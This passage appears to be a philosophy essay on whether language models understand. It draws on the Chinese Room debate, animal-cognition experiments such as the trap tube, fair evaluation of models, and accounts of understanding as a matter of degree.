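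Chalmers argues that what a brain is made of also makes no difference to conscious experience, as long as its parts do the same jobs. Suppose instead that replacing someone's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same jobs would eventually change what they experienced. Then two stages of the replacement must differ in experience even though less than a tenth of the brain differs between them. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that part beside the neural one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might turn an experience of red into one of blue, but the person could never remark on the change or react to it in any way, because every part would go on affecting the others as before. Chalmers finds this absurd and so rejects the supposition.

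Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of Searle, argued that Searle's view has a strange result: as chips replaced your neurons, you would keep talking as usual but eventually stop meaning anything by it. A defender of Searle can accept this. Anyone who thinks the biology matters has to say that this could happen without the speaker being able to report it.

If Chalmers is right, a computer could have a mind by reproducing the detailed causal organisation of a brain. Language models are organised very differently. His argument would therefore remove a general objection to the idea that computers can understand, but it is no reason to think that any particular model does.

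### Does it matter that nobody wrote the rules?

Schank's team wrote their program by hand, whereas a language model acquires its internal workings in training. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that this difference defeats the Chinese Room argument. It illustrates the point with a graph that plots animals by deadliness and speed, where a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). In training, a model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, which it uses to produce its replies. Searle's rulebook contained no such map. Models that also process images can connect the word "apple" to a picture of one.

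Searle's defenders can answer that his argument never depended on who wrote the rules. If the man in the room had a model's learned values, he could do the multiplications by hand, and he would see (8, 3) and (10, 10) without suspecting that they had anything to do with animals. He could also carry out the training by hand, adjusting numbers until the right shapes became more probable, without learning any Chinese. The pictures would reach him as more numbers, as they did when he was inside the robot.

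This is a good answer to the claim that a learned map must mean something to whoever uses it. It is less effective against a point that Chalmers made decades before chatbots. In a program like Schank's, the rules manipulate the same symbols that are supposed to have meaning. The symbol ELEPHANT has no internal structure, so it is easy to see it as an empty label. In a neural network, the rules apply to single nodes, which nobody expects to mean anything. Any meaning would belong to patterns across many nodes. We should therefore expect the man to find no meaning in the numbers he handles, whether or not the patterns have any.

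Searle extended his argument to networks. In one version, a gymnasium full of English speakers act as the nodes, and none of them understands Chinese. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, considers the extension fallacious because the lack of understanding in each person doesn't show that the gymnasium as a whole lacks it.

Intuitions about such scenes are also hard to assess. If a model used each of a trillion learned values once per token, a man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 31,000 years to produce one token. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make waves, but it moves far too slowly for them to be visible. Tim Maudlin replies that slowness doesn't itself prevent a system from thinking. If he is right, the man's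 pace is no reason to deny understanding, but it may still be a reason to distrust our sense that understanding is obviously absent.

### Grasping as an experience

Searle's 1980 paper hardly mentions consciousness. He later held that only states that are conscious, or could become conscious, have original meaning, and by 2010 he was describing the Chinese Room as an argument about consciousness as well. Terence Horgan agrees that the argument's real lesson is about consciousness. Harnad has argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

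Galen Strawson argued in *Mental Reality* (1994) that there is an experience of understanding, which he called understanding-experience. In his example, Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the news in French. Both men hear the same sounds, but their experiences are very different because Jacques experiences the sounds as meaning something. The example makes a good case that understanding-experience exists, but it doesn't show that Jacques's understanding consists in it, since the experience could be an effect of understanding.

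David Bourget defends the stronger claim in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017). Someone who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without fully grasping what they believe. Bourget thinks this is because to grasp a proposition is to have a conscious experience with that content. He finds this a better explanation than that the person can't draw enough inferences from the belief. A text-trained model can infer a good deal from "the tomatoes are red", such as that they are probably ready to pick. On Bourget's view, if the model has no experiences, it doesn't grasp the sentence, however many inferences it makes.

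Unconscious problem-solving is a difficulty for this view. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled putting a problem aside to go on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly saw that two kinds of transformation he had been working with were the same. He had apparently made the connection before he was aware of it. A defender can reply that the unconscious work led to understanding but wasn't yet understanding, which seems plausible for a sudden insight. The reply is less plausible for a sleeping surgeon, who still understands anatomy. To account for her, the defender has to say that being able to have the right experiences is enough. But then most of what distinguishes her from someone who never studied medicine is an unconscious state.

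Larry Hauser objects that the man in Searle's Chinese room concludes he doesn't understand Chinese because it seems to him that he doesn't. People usually know whether they understand a language, but the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. That would be a very odd sort of understanding, since he couldn't use it to order food, and Searle could reasonably ask how much it resembles understanding in the ordinary sense.

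People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. They then tried to write out how the devices worked, and many lowered their ratings. Bourget can reply that these people felt confident but lacked conscious awareness of how, for example, the parts of a zip fit together. This reply protects his view, but it makes introspection a poor guide to whether someone has the right experience.

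The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that separates experience from ability. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. You have the conscious experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14, but you say "12", and all your other reactions suit the question that was asked. Most people would hesitate to say that you had simply misunderstood, which suggests that understanding depends on more than the experience.

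Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough by itself either. A person can be fully conscious while copying hieroglyphs they cannot read. Similarly, even if a language model turned out to be conscious, it wouldn't follow that its words meant anything to it.

### Caring about getting it right

John Haugeland thought the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". In his view, genuine understanding requires a capacity for commitment in how one lives, which he was willing to call love. Suppose a chess player notices a pawn on a square it couldn't have reached legally. She can't just carry on, because if pieces can stand anywhere, she is no longer playing chess. She has to find out whether someone knocked the board or she misremembers the game. Her thoughts about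 the pawn can be right or wrong because she holds herself to a standard and won't accept violations of it.

Many language models can find and correct mistakes in their own answers. That wouldn't be enough for Haugeland, since a thermostat also corrects deviations and nothing is at stake for it. One objection is that a bored accountant may understand the figures without caring whether they are right. Haugeland can reply that he requires only the capacity for commitment, which the accountant exercises elsewhere. It is harder for him to say what would count as a machine having that capacity, if a lasting disposition to check, retract and correct its answers doesn't.

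### Meaningful sentences without a mind behind them

A system that lacks original meaning may still produce meaningful sentences. Emma Borg argues for this in a 2025 paper, according to Millière and Buckner. "Lisbon is in Portugal" means the same thing in English whoever or whatever produces it. Borg thinks a model's words inherit their meanings from the linguistic community, much as a speaker can inherit the reference of "Peano", but that the model lacks the original meaning that agency and conscious understanding require. A student could therefore learn where Lisbon is from a chatbot that doesn't understand what it has written.

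*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that models lack the intentions their outputs would need to have meaning, and that we can't simply assume deference to a community takes the place of those intentions. If the outputs are meaningless, it is hard to explain how people learn so much from chatbots, unless readers supply all the meaning themselves.

Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived meaning. He argues that nothing has original meaning, not even people, because we take the intentional stance towards one another for the same reason we take it towards a chess program. Others accept that some states have meaning in themselves but deny that this requires a mind. A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing even if everyone who looks at it takes him for someone else. That seems right about what the photograph shows, but the photograph understands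 nothing, so meaning that doesn't depend on interpreters can't be sufficient for understanding.

### Why a complete map of circuits might change nothing

In 1714 Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another but nothing that would explain a perception. Most philosophers who hold these views think researchers who traced every circuit in a language model would be in a similar position.

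For Searle, the map would describe the "formal shadow" of a process. A man with pencil and paper, or a network of pipes, could carry out the same computations, so the map couldn't show that the hardware had the causal powers of a brain. He would need a theory of how brains produce understanding, and then a study of the chips. Bourget would need to know which physical or computational states are conscious, which no list of features and circuits includes. Borg's claim about inherited meaning concerns the model's place in a linguistic community, which is outside the model.

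Interpretability could still correct some of the factual claims made in support of these views. For example, probes and interventions can refute the claim that a model only matches shapes and has no internal organisation corresponding to what the words are about. Researchers might also find out whether a model registers a conflict between its answer and other information it has, and whether that changes what it does next. Haugeland would regard such a mechanism as necessary at most. But someone persuaded by Chalmers's switch argument has a reason to take the map more seriously, because it describes the causal organisation on which Chalmers thinks both thought and experience depend. The argument doesn't establish how much of the brain's organisation a system must share.

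## How understanding has been judged in animals, and what makes a test fair

Psychologists have tried for more than a century to find out what animals understand without being able to ask them. Language models will answer any question, but they may be repeating an answer from their training text. The animal research is still useful here because many of its tests, whether animals passed or failed them, turned out to show less than researchers first thought.

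### Does thought require language?

In *Rational Animals* (1982), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language has no beliefs. He held that a belief about a tree needs a network of other beliefs, such as that trees grow, have leaves and need soil. No particular one of these is required, but if a creature had none of them, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree. When a dog chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up a tree, we naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the tree, but its barking can't show whether it has the rest of the network.

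Couto (2022) illustrates a related difficulty with a dog, Fido, who wags his tail because his owner is home. His owner is also the President of the United States. Fido's behaviour fits equally well with the belief that his owner is home and the belief that the President is home. Davidson thought only speech could justify such fine distinctions.

Davidson relied most on a further argument, which Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), sets out roughly like this:

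1. Anything that has thoughts such as beliefs, hopes and fears has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So anything that has such thoughts has language.

Davidson supported the second premise with the example of surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I realise that my belief was false. For the third, he argued that we get the idea of an objective truth, which our beliefs can fail to match, only by comparing our reactions to a shared object with someone else's. He called this triangulation and thought it required communication.

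José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), agrees that thinking about thoughts requires language but denies that thinking about the world does. An animal that sees gazelles drinking calmly might conclude that no lion is at the waterhole, without thinking about its own beliefs. Kristin Andrews offers a counterexample to the second premise: some autistic people speak and plainly have beliefs, but fail tests of attributing false beliefs to others. In a typical test, a character puts a toy in a box and leaves, someone moves the toy, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. Roskies makes a similar point about two- and three-year-olds, who say things like "I think the ball is under the bed" but usually fail such tests until they are about four. Some researchers think nonverbal versions of the test show that infants understand false belief. If they are right,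 the evidence from young children counts against the third premise instead.

Davidson may have meant something less demanding by "the concept of belief", such that having it only requires understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies replies that even infants can be surprised. In one experiment, five-month-olds saw one toy go behind a screen, then another. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. This shows that the infants expected two toys. But Davidson used "surprise" to mean recognising that one's expectation was false, and it is less clear that the infants did that.

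Couto thinks Davidson doubted that animals have thoughts but never meant to deny it. On this reading, saying that Fido believes his owner is home helps us predict what he will do, but attributing beliefs to a heat-seeking missile might help us predict its behaviour too. Because Fido can't speak, we can't establish that he literally has the belief. Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), defends a middle position, that animals can have simple thoughts. That seems the more reasonable conclusion from the network argument, since a dog might have a small network of beliefs about trees, such as that cats climb them and dogs can't.

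Davidson left open whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came into being. Unlike the dog, a language model produces sentences to interpret. But a model that has received only text has never reacted to the same tree as the person it is talking to, so it is doubtful that Davidson's triangulation could begin.

### Thoughts that recombine

Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He held that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. His reason was that thinking "the cat is in the tree" draws on two abilities, one for thinking about the cat and one for thinking about things being in the tree. If the dog can think that the cat is in the tree and that the ball is under the sofa, it should also be able to think that the cat is under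 the sofa. If it can't, we have less reason to suppose it was thinking about the cat as something separate from the whole situation.

Elisabeth Camp argues that a thinker can satisfy the constraint to a greater or lesser degree. She discusses baboons, which keep track of how the females in their troop rank. They react strongly to recordings in which a high-ranking female seems to submit to a low-ranking one, so they can apparently represent either female as dominant. They may be able to do this for any pair in the troop but be unable to combine what they know about those females with what they know about food or tools.

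Hurley suggests in *Making sense of animals* that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", meaning that they can act for reasons in some contexts but can't use those reasons in others. In Sarah Boysen's experiments, for example, a chimpanzee chose between two dishes of sweets, and the dish it pointed to went to another chimpanzee. The animals kept pointing to the larger amount, although this left them with the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which these chimpanzees had learnt, they could point to the smaller number and get more sweets.

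A defender of the full constraint can say that an ability confined to one setting isn't yet a concept. Camp's view has the advantage of letting us describe what an animal with such an ability can do without having to say that it has either full concepts or none. It also gives researchers something to measure, namely how widely an animal can recombine what it represents.

### The trap tube

The best-known test of whether animals understand causes uses a clear horizontal tube with a hole in the middle and a trap beneath it. Food lies in the tube to one side of the hole, and the animal has to push it out with a stick. The food falls into the trap if the animal pushes from the end nearer the food, but comes out of the tube if it pushes from the farther end.

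*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) describes a test in which four capuchins used a stick to push food out of a tube without losing it in a trap in the middle. Each monkey had 140 trials. Three performed at chance, while the fourth succeeded on 95% of its last 60 trials. The researchers then moved the trap away from the centre, so that pushing from the end farther from the food could lose it. The fourth monkey still pushed from that end and succeeded only about 20% of the time. It had learnt which end to push from based on distance, and nothing suggested that it knew what the trap did.

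The results for chimpanzees were less clear. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) tested five in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. Two succeeded, and they also coped with an off-centre trap. The researchers concluded that these two probably understood how their action led to the outcome. But one made its only mistake on its first off-centre trial, and the other made three errors in 30 trials, so they may have started with the distance rule and quickly replaced it.

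Daniel Povinelli described a different control in *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000). Only one of his chimpanzees, Megan, learnt to solve the trap tube. He and James Reaux then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and couldn't catch anything. Megan still pushed from the farther end on 39 of 40 trials. They concluded that she didn't understand how the trap worked. Povinelli came to think that chimpanzees reason about what they can perceive but not about unobservable causes such as gravity.

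An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, which weakens this control. Ten university students who tried similar tubes reliably avoided traps that worked, but when the trap was inverted and the food was off-centre, they also pushed from the end farther from the food on 36 of 40 trials. Pushing from that end moves the food a shorter distance. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, add that passing the control is inconclusive too. An animal that starts pushing from either end might understand that the trap no longer matters, or might not recognise the inverted trap as the thing it had learnt to avoid.

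Small changes to the apparatus also made a large difference. In one experiment that Seed and colleagues describe, 20 chimpanzees faced a table with a trap in it. When they had to choose between two rakes already in position, they performed at chance over the first ten trials. When they had one rake and placed it themselves, 80% raked from the correct side on their first attempt. In another experiment, all eight chimpanzees solved a trap problem when they could move the food with their fingers. So some of the earlier failures probably had more to do with handling tools than with understanding traps.

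Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006) designed a better control in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*. Each tube had two traps, and the birds pulled the food along with a stick already inside. One trap had a black disc across the bottom and caught the food. The other was harmless: the food either slid over a disc across the top or, if there was no disc, fell through to the bird. Seven of eight rooks learnt to avoid the working trap, in 30 to 140 trials. When the researchers swapped one kind of harmless trap for the other, all seven succeeded immediately.

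The rooks might have learnt only to avoid a disc at the bottom. The researchers therefore built two more tubes, each with both harmless traps but no working trap. They blocked the ends of one tube, so the food could come out only through the open hole and the bird had to pull away from the disc. They lowered the other tube onto the shelf, so nothing could fall out and the bird had to pull towards the disc. A bird that always responded to the disc in the same way could not solve both tubes. Six rooks performed at chance, but one female solved both. The researchers called her result "suggestive", since she might have worked out a more abstract rule without understanding any unobservable force. One chimpanzee later passed an equivalent pair of tests.

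Seed and colleagues also describe a more direct test of learning from visual cues. Apes chose between a broken string and an intact one, each tied to food. Five of six chimpanzees and three of six bonobos learnt to pull the intact one. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the researchers stuck a broken and an intact piece of string on it, directly above the real ones. None of the apes solved this in 100 trials, although the visible gap was just as reliable a guide. This counts against the idea that the apes were learning to avoid any visible gap.

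Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that researchers who use tests of this kind assume a task can be familiar enough for an animal to make sense of but new enough to force it to reason, and have no principled way to find such a task. The objection applies to some extent even to the string experiment, because apes may have inherited or learnt a special sensitivity to gaps in real objects. But that proposal is more specific than "they learnt a visual cue", and researchers could test it.

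### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher psychological capacity if a lower one can explain it. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony put his head through one gap in the railings after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then slowly get quicker at it. A passer-by who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

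Explaining behaviour by a lower capacity isn't always simpler, although people often defend Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations. To explain an ape's success without assuming it understands support, we might need one learnt rule for tubes, another for tables and another for cups that slide over holes. It could be simpler to suppose that the ape knows that unsupported things fall. Seed and colleagues report some evidence for a common ability. Apes that did well at inferring which cup still held food after sliding over a covered hole also tended to do well on some trap tasks.

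If chimpanzees and people behave alike, one mechanism inherited from a common ancestor may be a simpler hypothesis than two separate ones. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike capacities in animals. Morgan himself allowed explanations that appealed to higher mental capacities when there was independent evidence that the animal had them. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks we don't need a special rule against over-generous interpretation, because "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

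Morgan's canon is even harder to apply to language models. Retrieving a memorised answer seems to be a lower capacity than calculating one, but memorising every sum would take far more storage than learning to add.

### Holding models to a human standard

Cameron Buckner argues that researchers often compare animals with an idealised human. He calls this "anthropofabulation", which combines a human-centred definition of a capacity with an exaggerated idea of how well people exercise it. Testing students with inverted traps exposed one such exaggeration, the easy assumption that people who understood the trap would ignore it.

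Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how well someone does on a particular occasion. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that critics may demand nearly perfect grammar from a language model while dismissing people's grammatical mistakes as slips. We need a reason to excuse one set of mistakes and not the other.

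Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two further mistakes. The first is "auxiliary oversight", treating every failure as a lack of competence when something else may have caused it. An animal can fail the mirror test of self-recognition because it doesn't care about the mark on its face. A model can fail a grammar test because of how someone asks the question. Researchers can ask it which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because it doesn't also require the model to make judgements about sentences.

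A fair comparison also requires matching conditions. In one study, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

It isn't always clear which of a test's demands are auxiliary, meaning separate from the ability being tested. Some language models matched or beat average human performance on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ. The models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet.

 

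Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting letter positions. They said models did this badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter, while people could look back at the alphabet. Giving a model the tool is a sensible check, because if the model then succeeds, it had probably found the analogy earlier and failed at the counting. A critic could still say that keeping track of positions is part of solving this kind of analogy.

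Models may also need more computation than a test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that could refine its internal state repeatedly before answering. One passage described someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

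This defence could be used to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf limit it by asking whether the failure comes from parts of the system that don't explain its successes. Researchers can investigate this by looking inside the model. A hidden competence is only a possibility until someone has done that, or has removed the suspected obstacle and seen performance improve.

The other mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from ours. If a model has learnt a general way to add, it can add, even if no person does it that way. Human beings are the only clear example we have of thinking with language, so one might object that we have no other standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for research, but not as a definition of what it may find. Someone who thinks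 understanding depends on biology or consciousness will not accept this, because for them the difference in method or material may be what matters.

### Which tests carry over to language models

The logic of the rook experiment applies well to language models. Researchers can write pairs of problems in which the same striking detail calls for opposite answers, and check whether a model responds to the detail or to the causal situation. They can also give people the same problems with the same instructions and examples. The string experiment is harder to adapt. It was informative because apes are poor at learning arbitrary cues, but BERT came close to human scores on a set of arguments by exploiting such cues.

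The probabilities a model assigns to different continuations are roughly comparable to infant looking times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model without chat training may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format but still show the relevant competence in its probabilities. A low probability, like a long look from an infant, shows that an outcome was unexpected, but not that the model recognised its own mistake.

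The generality constraint needs a stricter test for models than for animals. A model can write "the cat is under the sofa" as easily as any other sentence, so producing a new combination is weak evidence that it meets the constraint. Researchers would have to check whether it draws the right conclusions from combinations that are unlikely to have appeared in its training data. For example, they could ask where the cat will be if someone carries the sofa upstairs.

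Famous tests fail when researchers reuse them unchanged on language models. Unlike a rook, a model may have read the original trap-tube experiments, the inverted-trap control and the criticisms of that control. If it says that an inverted trap makes no difference, it may be repeating what it read. The story of the moved toy has the same problem, since it appears in many textbooks. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend new materials and careful controls. Changing only the characters' names is a weak precaution, because the model may still recognise the plot. It is better to change the story so that the remembered answer would be wrong, for instance by putting the toy in a transparent box.

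## Whether understanding comes in degrees or has a threshold

Animals and language models often pass one test of understanding and fail another that looks much the same. GPT-4 knew how to balance a ball and a box but usually went wrong when the question said "sphere" and "cube". It is tempting to say that such a system understands to some degree. People who say this could mean any of five things, which are easy to tell apart if the subject is the tides:

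1. Understanding is a single quantity, like temperature. Of any two people, either one understands the tides better or they understand them equally well.
2. Understanding is a profile on several dimensions. A sailor may be better at predicting high water and a physics student better at explaining it, and neither has to come out ahead overall.
3. Understanding comes in ordered kinds. Following someone else's explanation of the tides might be one kind, and working out the tides on another planet a higher one.
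4. Understanding has a threshold, with degrees above it. A printed tide table understands nothing, while the sailor and the student both understand something.
5. The word "understands" is vague. No exact number of facts about the tides is enough to understand them, just as no exact height makes someone tall.

Some of these claims are compatible. A profile can have a threshold on each dimension, and a vague word can describe a precise quantity, as "hot" describes temperature. But the vagueness of "understand" doesn't show that everything understands a little, just as the vagueness of "bald" doesn't show that a man with a full head of hair is slightly bald.

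### Nearness to complete knowledge

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, first describes the best possible understanding of something and then measures people's understanding by how close it comes to that. He argues against starting, as most philosophers of understanding had, with outright attributions, which say that someone understands without saying how well.

The best possible understanding of the Earth, for example, includes knowing all the truths about its size, its composition and its relations to other things, such as its path around the sun. This knowledge must also be well connected. Suppose someone learns four facts about a piece of litmus paper: a drop of liquid turned it from blue to red, only acids do this, the liquid is an acid, and the paper turned red because the liquid is an acid. Each fact came from a different person speaking a different language, and the learner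 hasn't yet put them together. Kelp thinks this person understands little or nothing about what happened, and that learning more facts in the same way wouldn't help. The person has to base some of these beliefs on others, believing that the liquid is an acid because the paper turned red and only acids do that.

Kareem Khalifa had proposed a different ideal, which is to know a correct and good explanation. Kelp objects that someone who knows even the best explanation can still improve. For example, a student learns from a teacher that an object's mass doesn't affect how fast it accelerates as it falls. The student then hears Aristotle's view that heavier things fall faster, and can't tell which is right. Later the student learns Galileo's thought experiment. If Aristotle were right, tying a light stone to a heavy one should make the heavy one fall faster, because the pair weighs more, but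 also slower, because the light stone holds it back. The student now understands falling bodies better, although they accept the same explanation they started with.

Kelp's account measures understanding by completeness and connection, which can vary separately. One person may know ninety facts about the tides and have connected few of them, while another knows sixty and has connected them all. Kelp is tempted to call the two dimensions breadth and depth, but he gives no formula for combining them into a single quantity.

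On his account, the context sets a task for deciding whether a person understands a subject outright. They count as understanding it if their knowledge is close enough to the ideal that they would probably succeed at the task, given the necessary skills and good conditions. For small children, the task might be a few easy multiple-choice questions. Because the test assumes the necessary skills, dyslexic students who may know the material but be unable to show it in an exam can still count as understanding it. So could a language model that fails a letter puzzle only because it counts badly, provided that counting isn't part of understanding the puzzle.

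Language models face a bigger obstacle, because knowledge normally requires belief. A model without beliefs would be at the bottom of this scale, however good its answers were. Kelp notes that his arguments against rival accounts would work equally well if understanding required only justified belief, but a model would still need beliefs.

### A commitment and three dimensions

In *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, Baumberger (2019) also starts from the idea that understanding comes in degrees, but he doubts that perfect understanding is the same in every context. He is more critical of theories that begin with a minimal kind of understanding and then describe how to improve it. If the minimum leaves out some of the ways in which understanding can improve, good understanding seems to be understanding plus something else. If it includes them all, it is probably too demanding to be a minimum.

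Baumberger doesn't try to capture every ordinary use of the word "understanding", which he considers too varied and vague for his purpose of making sense of what science achieves. He uses Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that is similar enough to serve the same purpose. He allows that it may be reasonable to reject some cases in which people would naturally say that an animal understands. Someone with a different purpose, such as deciding whether to trust a chatbot, could reasonably want a different concept.

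On his account, a person understands a subject by means of a theory, a term he uses broadly enough to include computer models, works of history and diagrams. The person must be sufficiently committed to the theory, meaning disposed to rely on it when a relevant question comes up. They don't have to believe it. Climate scientists, for example, rely on models that they know contain simplifications. How well a committed person understands the subject depends on how well they grasp the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified their commitment is.

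Baumberger argues for each dimension by comparing cases that differ in only one respect. If two climate scientists can run the same model equally well, but only one can estimate, without running it, how the results would change if some component were different, that scientist has the better grasp. A new model that represents the carbon cycle fits the facts better than one that leaves it out, and may improve understanding even if it predicts no better. A scientist who can check how accurate a model is has a better justification than one who relies on colleagues. But becoming more strongly committed to a model doesn't improve a scientist's understanding of the climate.

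The commitment condition is harder to support in this way. Baumberger admits that it is difficult to find a case that isolates it, because people who lack commitment to a theory usually lack justification for it too, or the theory is wrong. He considers Richard, the investigator who worked out correctly why the Challenger exploded and then lost confidence because of a cover-up. In his view, the explosion can be understood through Richard's explanation, but Richard no longer understands it.

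This condition may be easier for a language model to meet than a requirement of belief. Baumberger describes commitment as adopting a policy, partly so that research groups and people working with computers can count as understanding. A language model can describe Ptolemy's circles as fluently as Newton's laws, so its fluency is not evidence of commitment to either. If it consistently used Newton's laws to answer questions about the planets, even when nobody had mentioned Newton, that would be some evidence of a policy.

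### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose we could score two systems, A and B, on the three dimensions for their understanding of the climate. To compare them overall, we multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Baumberger says that a good grasp matters more than a close fit in many educational contexts, but that fit matters more when people want reliable regional projections. A teacher might therefore give grasp, fit and justification the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while a forecaster might use 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

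| System | Grasp | Fit to the facts | Justification | Teacher's total | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

For example, the teacher gives A a total of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. The teacher ranks A above B, while the forecaster, who agrees about every score, ranks B above A. If *w*₁ is the weight for grasp and *w*₂ the weight for fit, A's total exceeds B's by 0.2(*w*₁ − *w*₂), so A ranks higher whenever grasp has more weight than fit.

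Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. A system C that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would rank above both A and B for anyone who gave some weight to both grasp and fit. So someone who rejects all weighting can still say that C understands the climate best, but cannot rank A against B.

A threshold can apply to the total or to a single component. If a total of 0.7 is enough for outright understanding, the teacher can say that both systems understand the climate, but the forecaster can say this only of B. If the forecaster also requires at least 0.7 for fit alone, no improvement in A's grasp can make up for its shortfall in fit. Baumberger allows either kind of threshold.

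A system D could score 0.95 for grasp and 0.9 for fit but have no commitment to the theory. D would have no rank on this account, not even last, because the three dimensions measure how well something understands only if it meets the commitment condition. D would also have no score on the third dimension, justification, because that measures how well founded a commitment is.

Real cases have no scores, and Baumberger thinks that assessing how well someone understands will always take informal judgement. He leaves open how to set the weights. A reviewer pointed out that, without weights, the account doesn't settle many cases where people have a clear opinion. Baumberger replied that we can use some of those opinions to set the weights and others to test the result, as scientists use one part of a dataset to adjust a model and another to check it.

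In *Understanding Attribution*, Morales Carbonell discusses weighted totals of this kind and concludes that it is misleading to speak of *the* degree of someone's understanding. "Understands more" seems to be about how much a person grasps, while "understands better" also depends on how firmly they grasp it. He thinks context can change which dimensions count and how much weight each has, and he criticises Kelp for applying one ideal everywhere. Two critics may understand a painting in incompatible ways without either being closer to a perfect understanding of it. This is plausible for paintings but much less so for the tides, where the facts don't depend on anyone's perspective.

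### Whose standard counts?

Bachmann, in *The Epistemology of Understanding*, complains that neither Kelp nor Baumberger makes clear whose context sets the threshold. He thinks it is the context of the person attributing the understanding. In his example, Martin is on a beach with his daughter, who asks whether he understands the tides. He says yes and explains how the moon causes them. That evening, a physicist friend points out that Martin left out the sun, without which there would be no spring or neap tides, and several other things that Martin didn't know. Martin concludes that he doesn't understand the tides after all.

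For Bachmann, both of Martin's statements are true. On the beach he only had to be able to answer his daughter's likely questions, and in the pub he would have had to answer a physicist's. But one could also say that Martin overestimated his understanding on the beach and realized this in the pub. The example would be stronger if he had known about the sun's influence all along and left it out because his daughter was young.

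If the standard shifts in this way, a parent who says a chatbot understands the tides and an oceanographer who says it doesn't could both be right. They would be disagreeing about how much understanding is enough. That can't explain the dispute between people who think language models understand something and people who think they understand nothing, because lowering the threshold wouldn't change the mind of someone who puts the amount at zero.

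### Levels of understanding

In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) builds a formal logic for ordered standards of understanding. The formula *U*ᵢⁿ*φ* means that person *i* meets the *n*th standard for understanding why *φ* is true. Level 1 represents minimal understanding, level 2 everyday understanding, and some higher level a typical scientist's understanding. Ideal understanding is a limit, defined as meeting the standard for every finite *n*.

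A child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may meet the lowest standard for understanding the Earth's orbit. In a university seminar we might not say that the child understands it, but Wei points out that this is because the seminar has a higher standard, not because the child understands nothing.

By this logic, anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones. That is reasonable if we define each standard to include those below it, and it usually works for people, who tend to learn simple explanations first. Language models learn in a different order. If a model could solve the seminar's problems about orbits but failed the child's question, we would have to say either that it hadn't really met the seminar's standard or that these levels don't suit it. Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers avoid part of this difficulty because a model can be on different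 tiers for different tasks.

### Dennett on competence and comprehension

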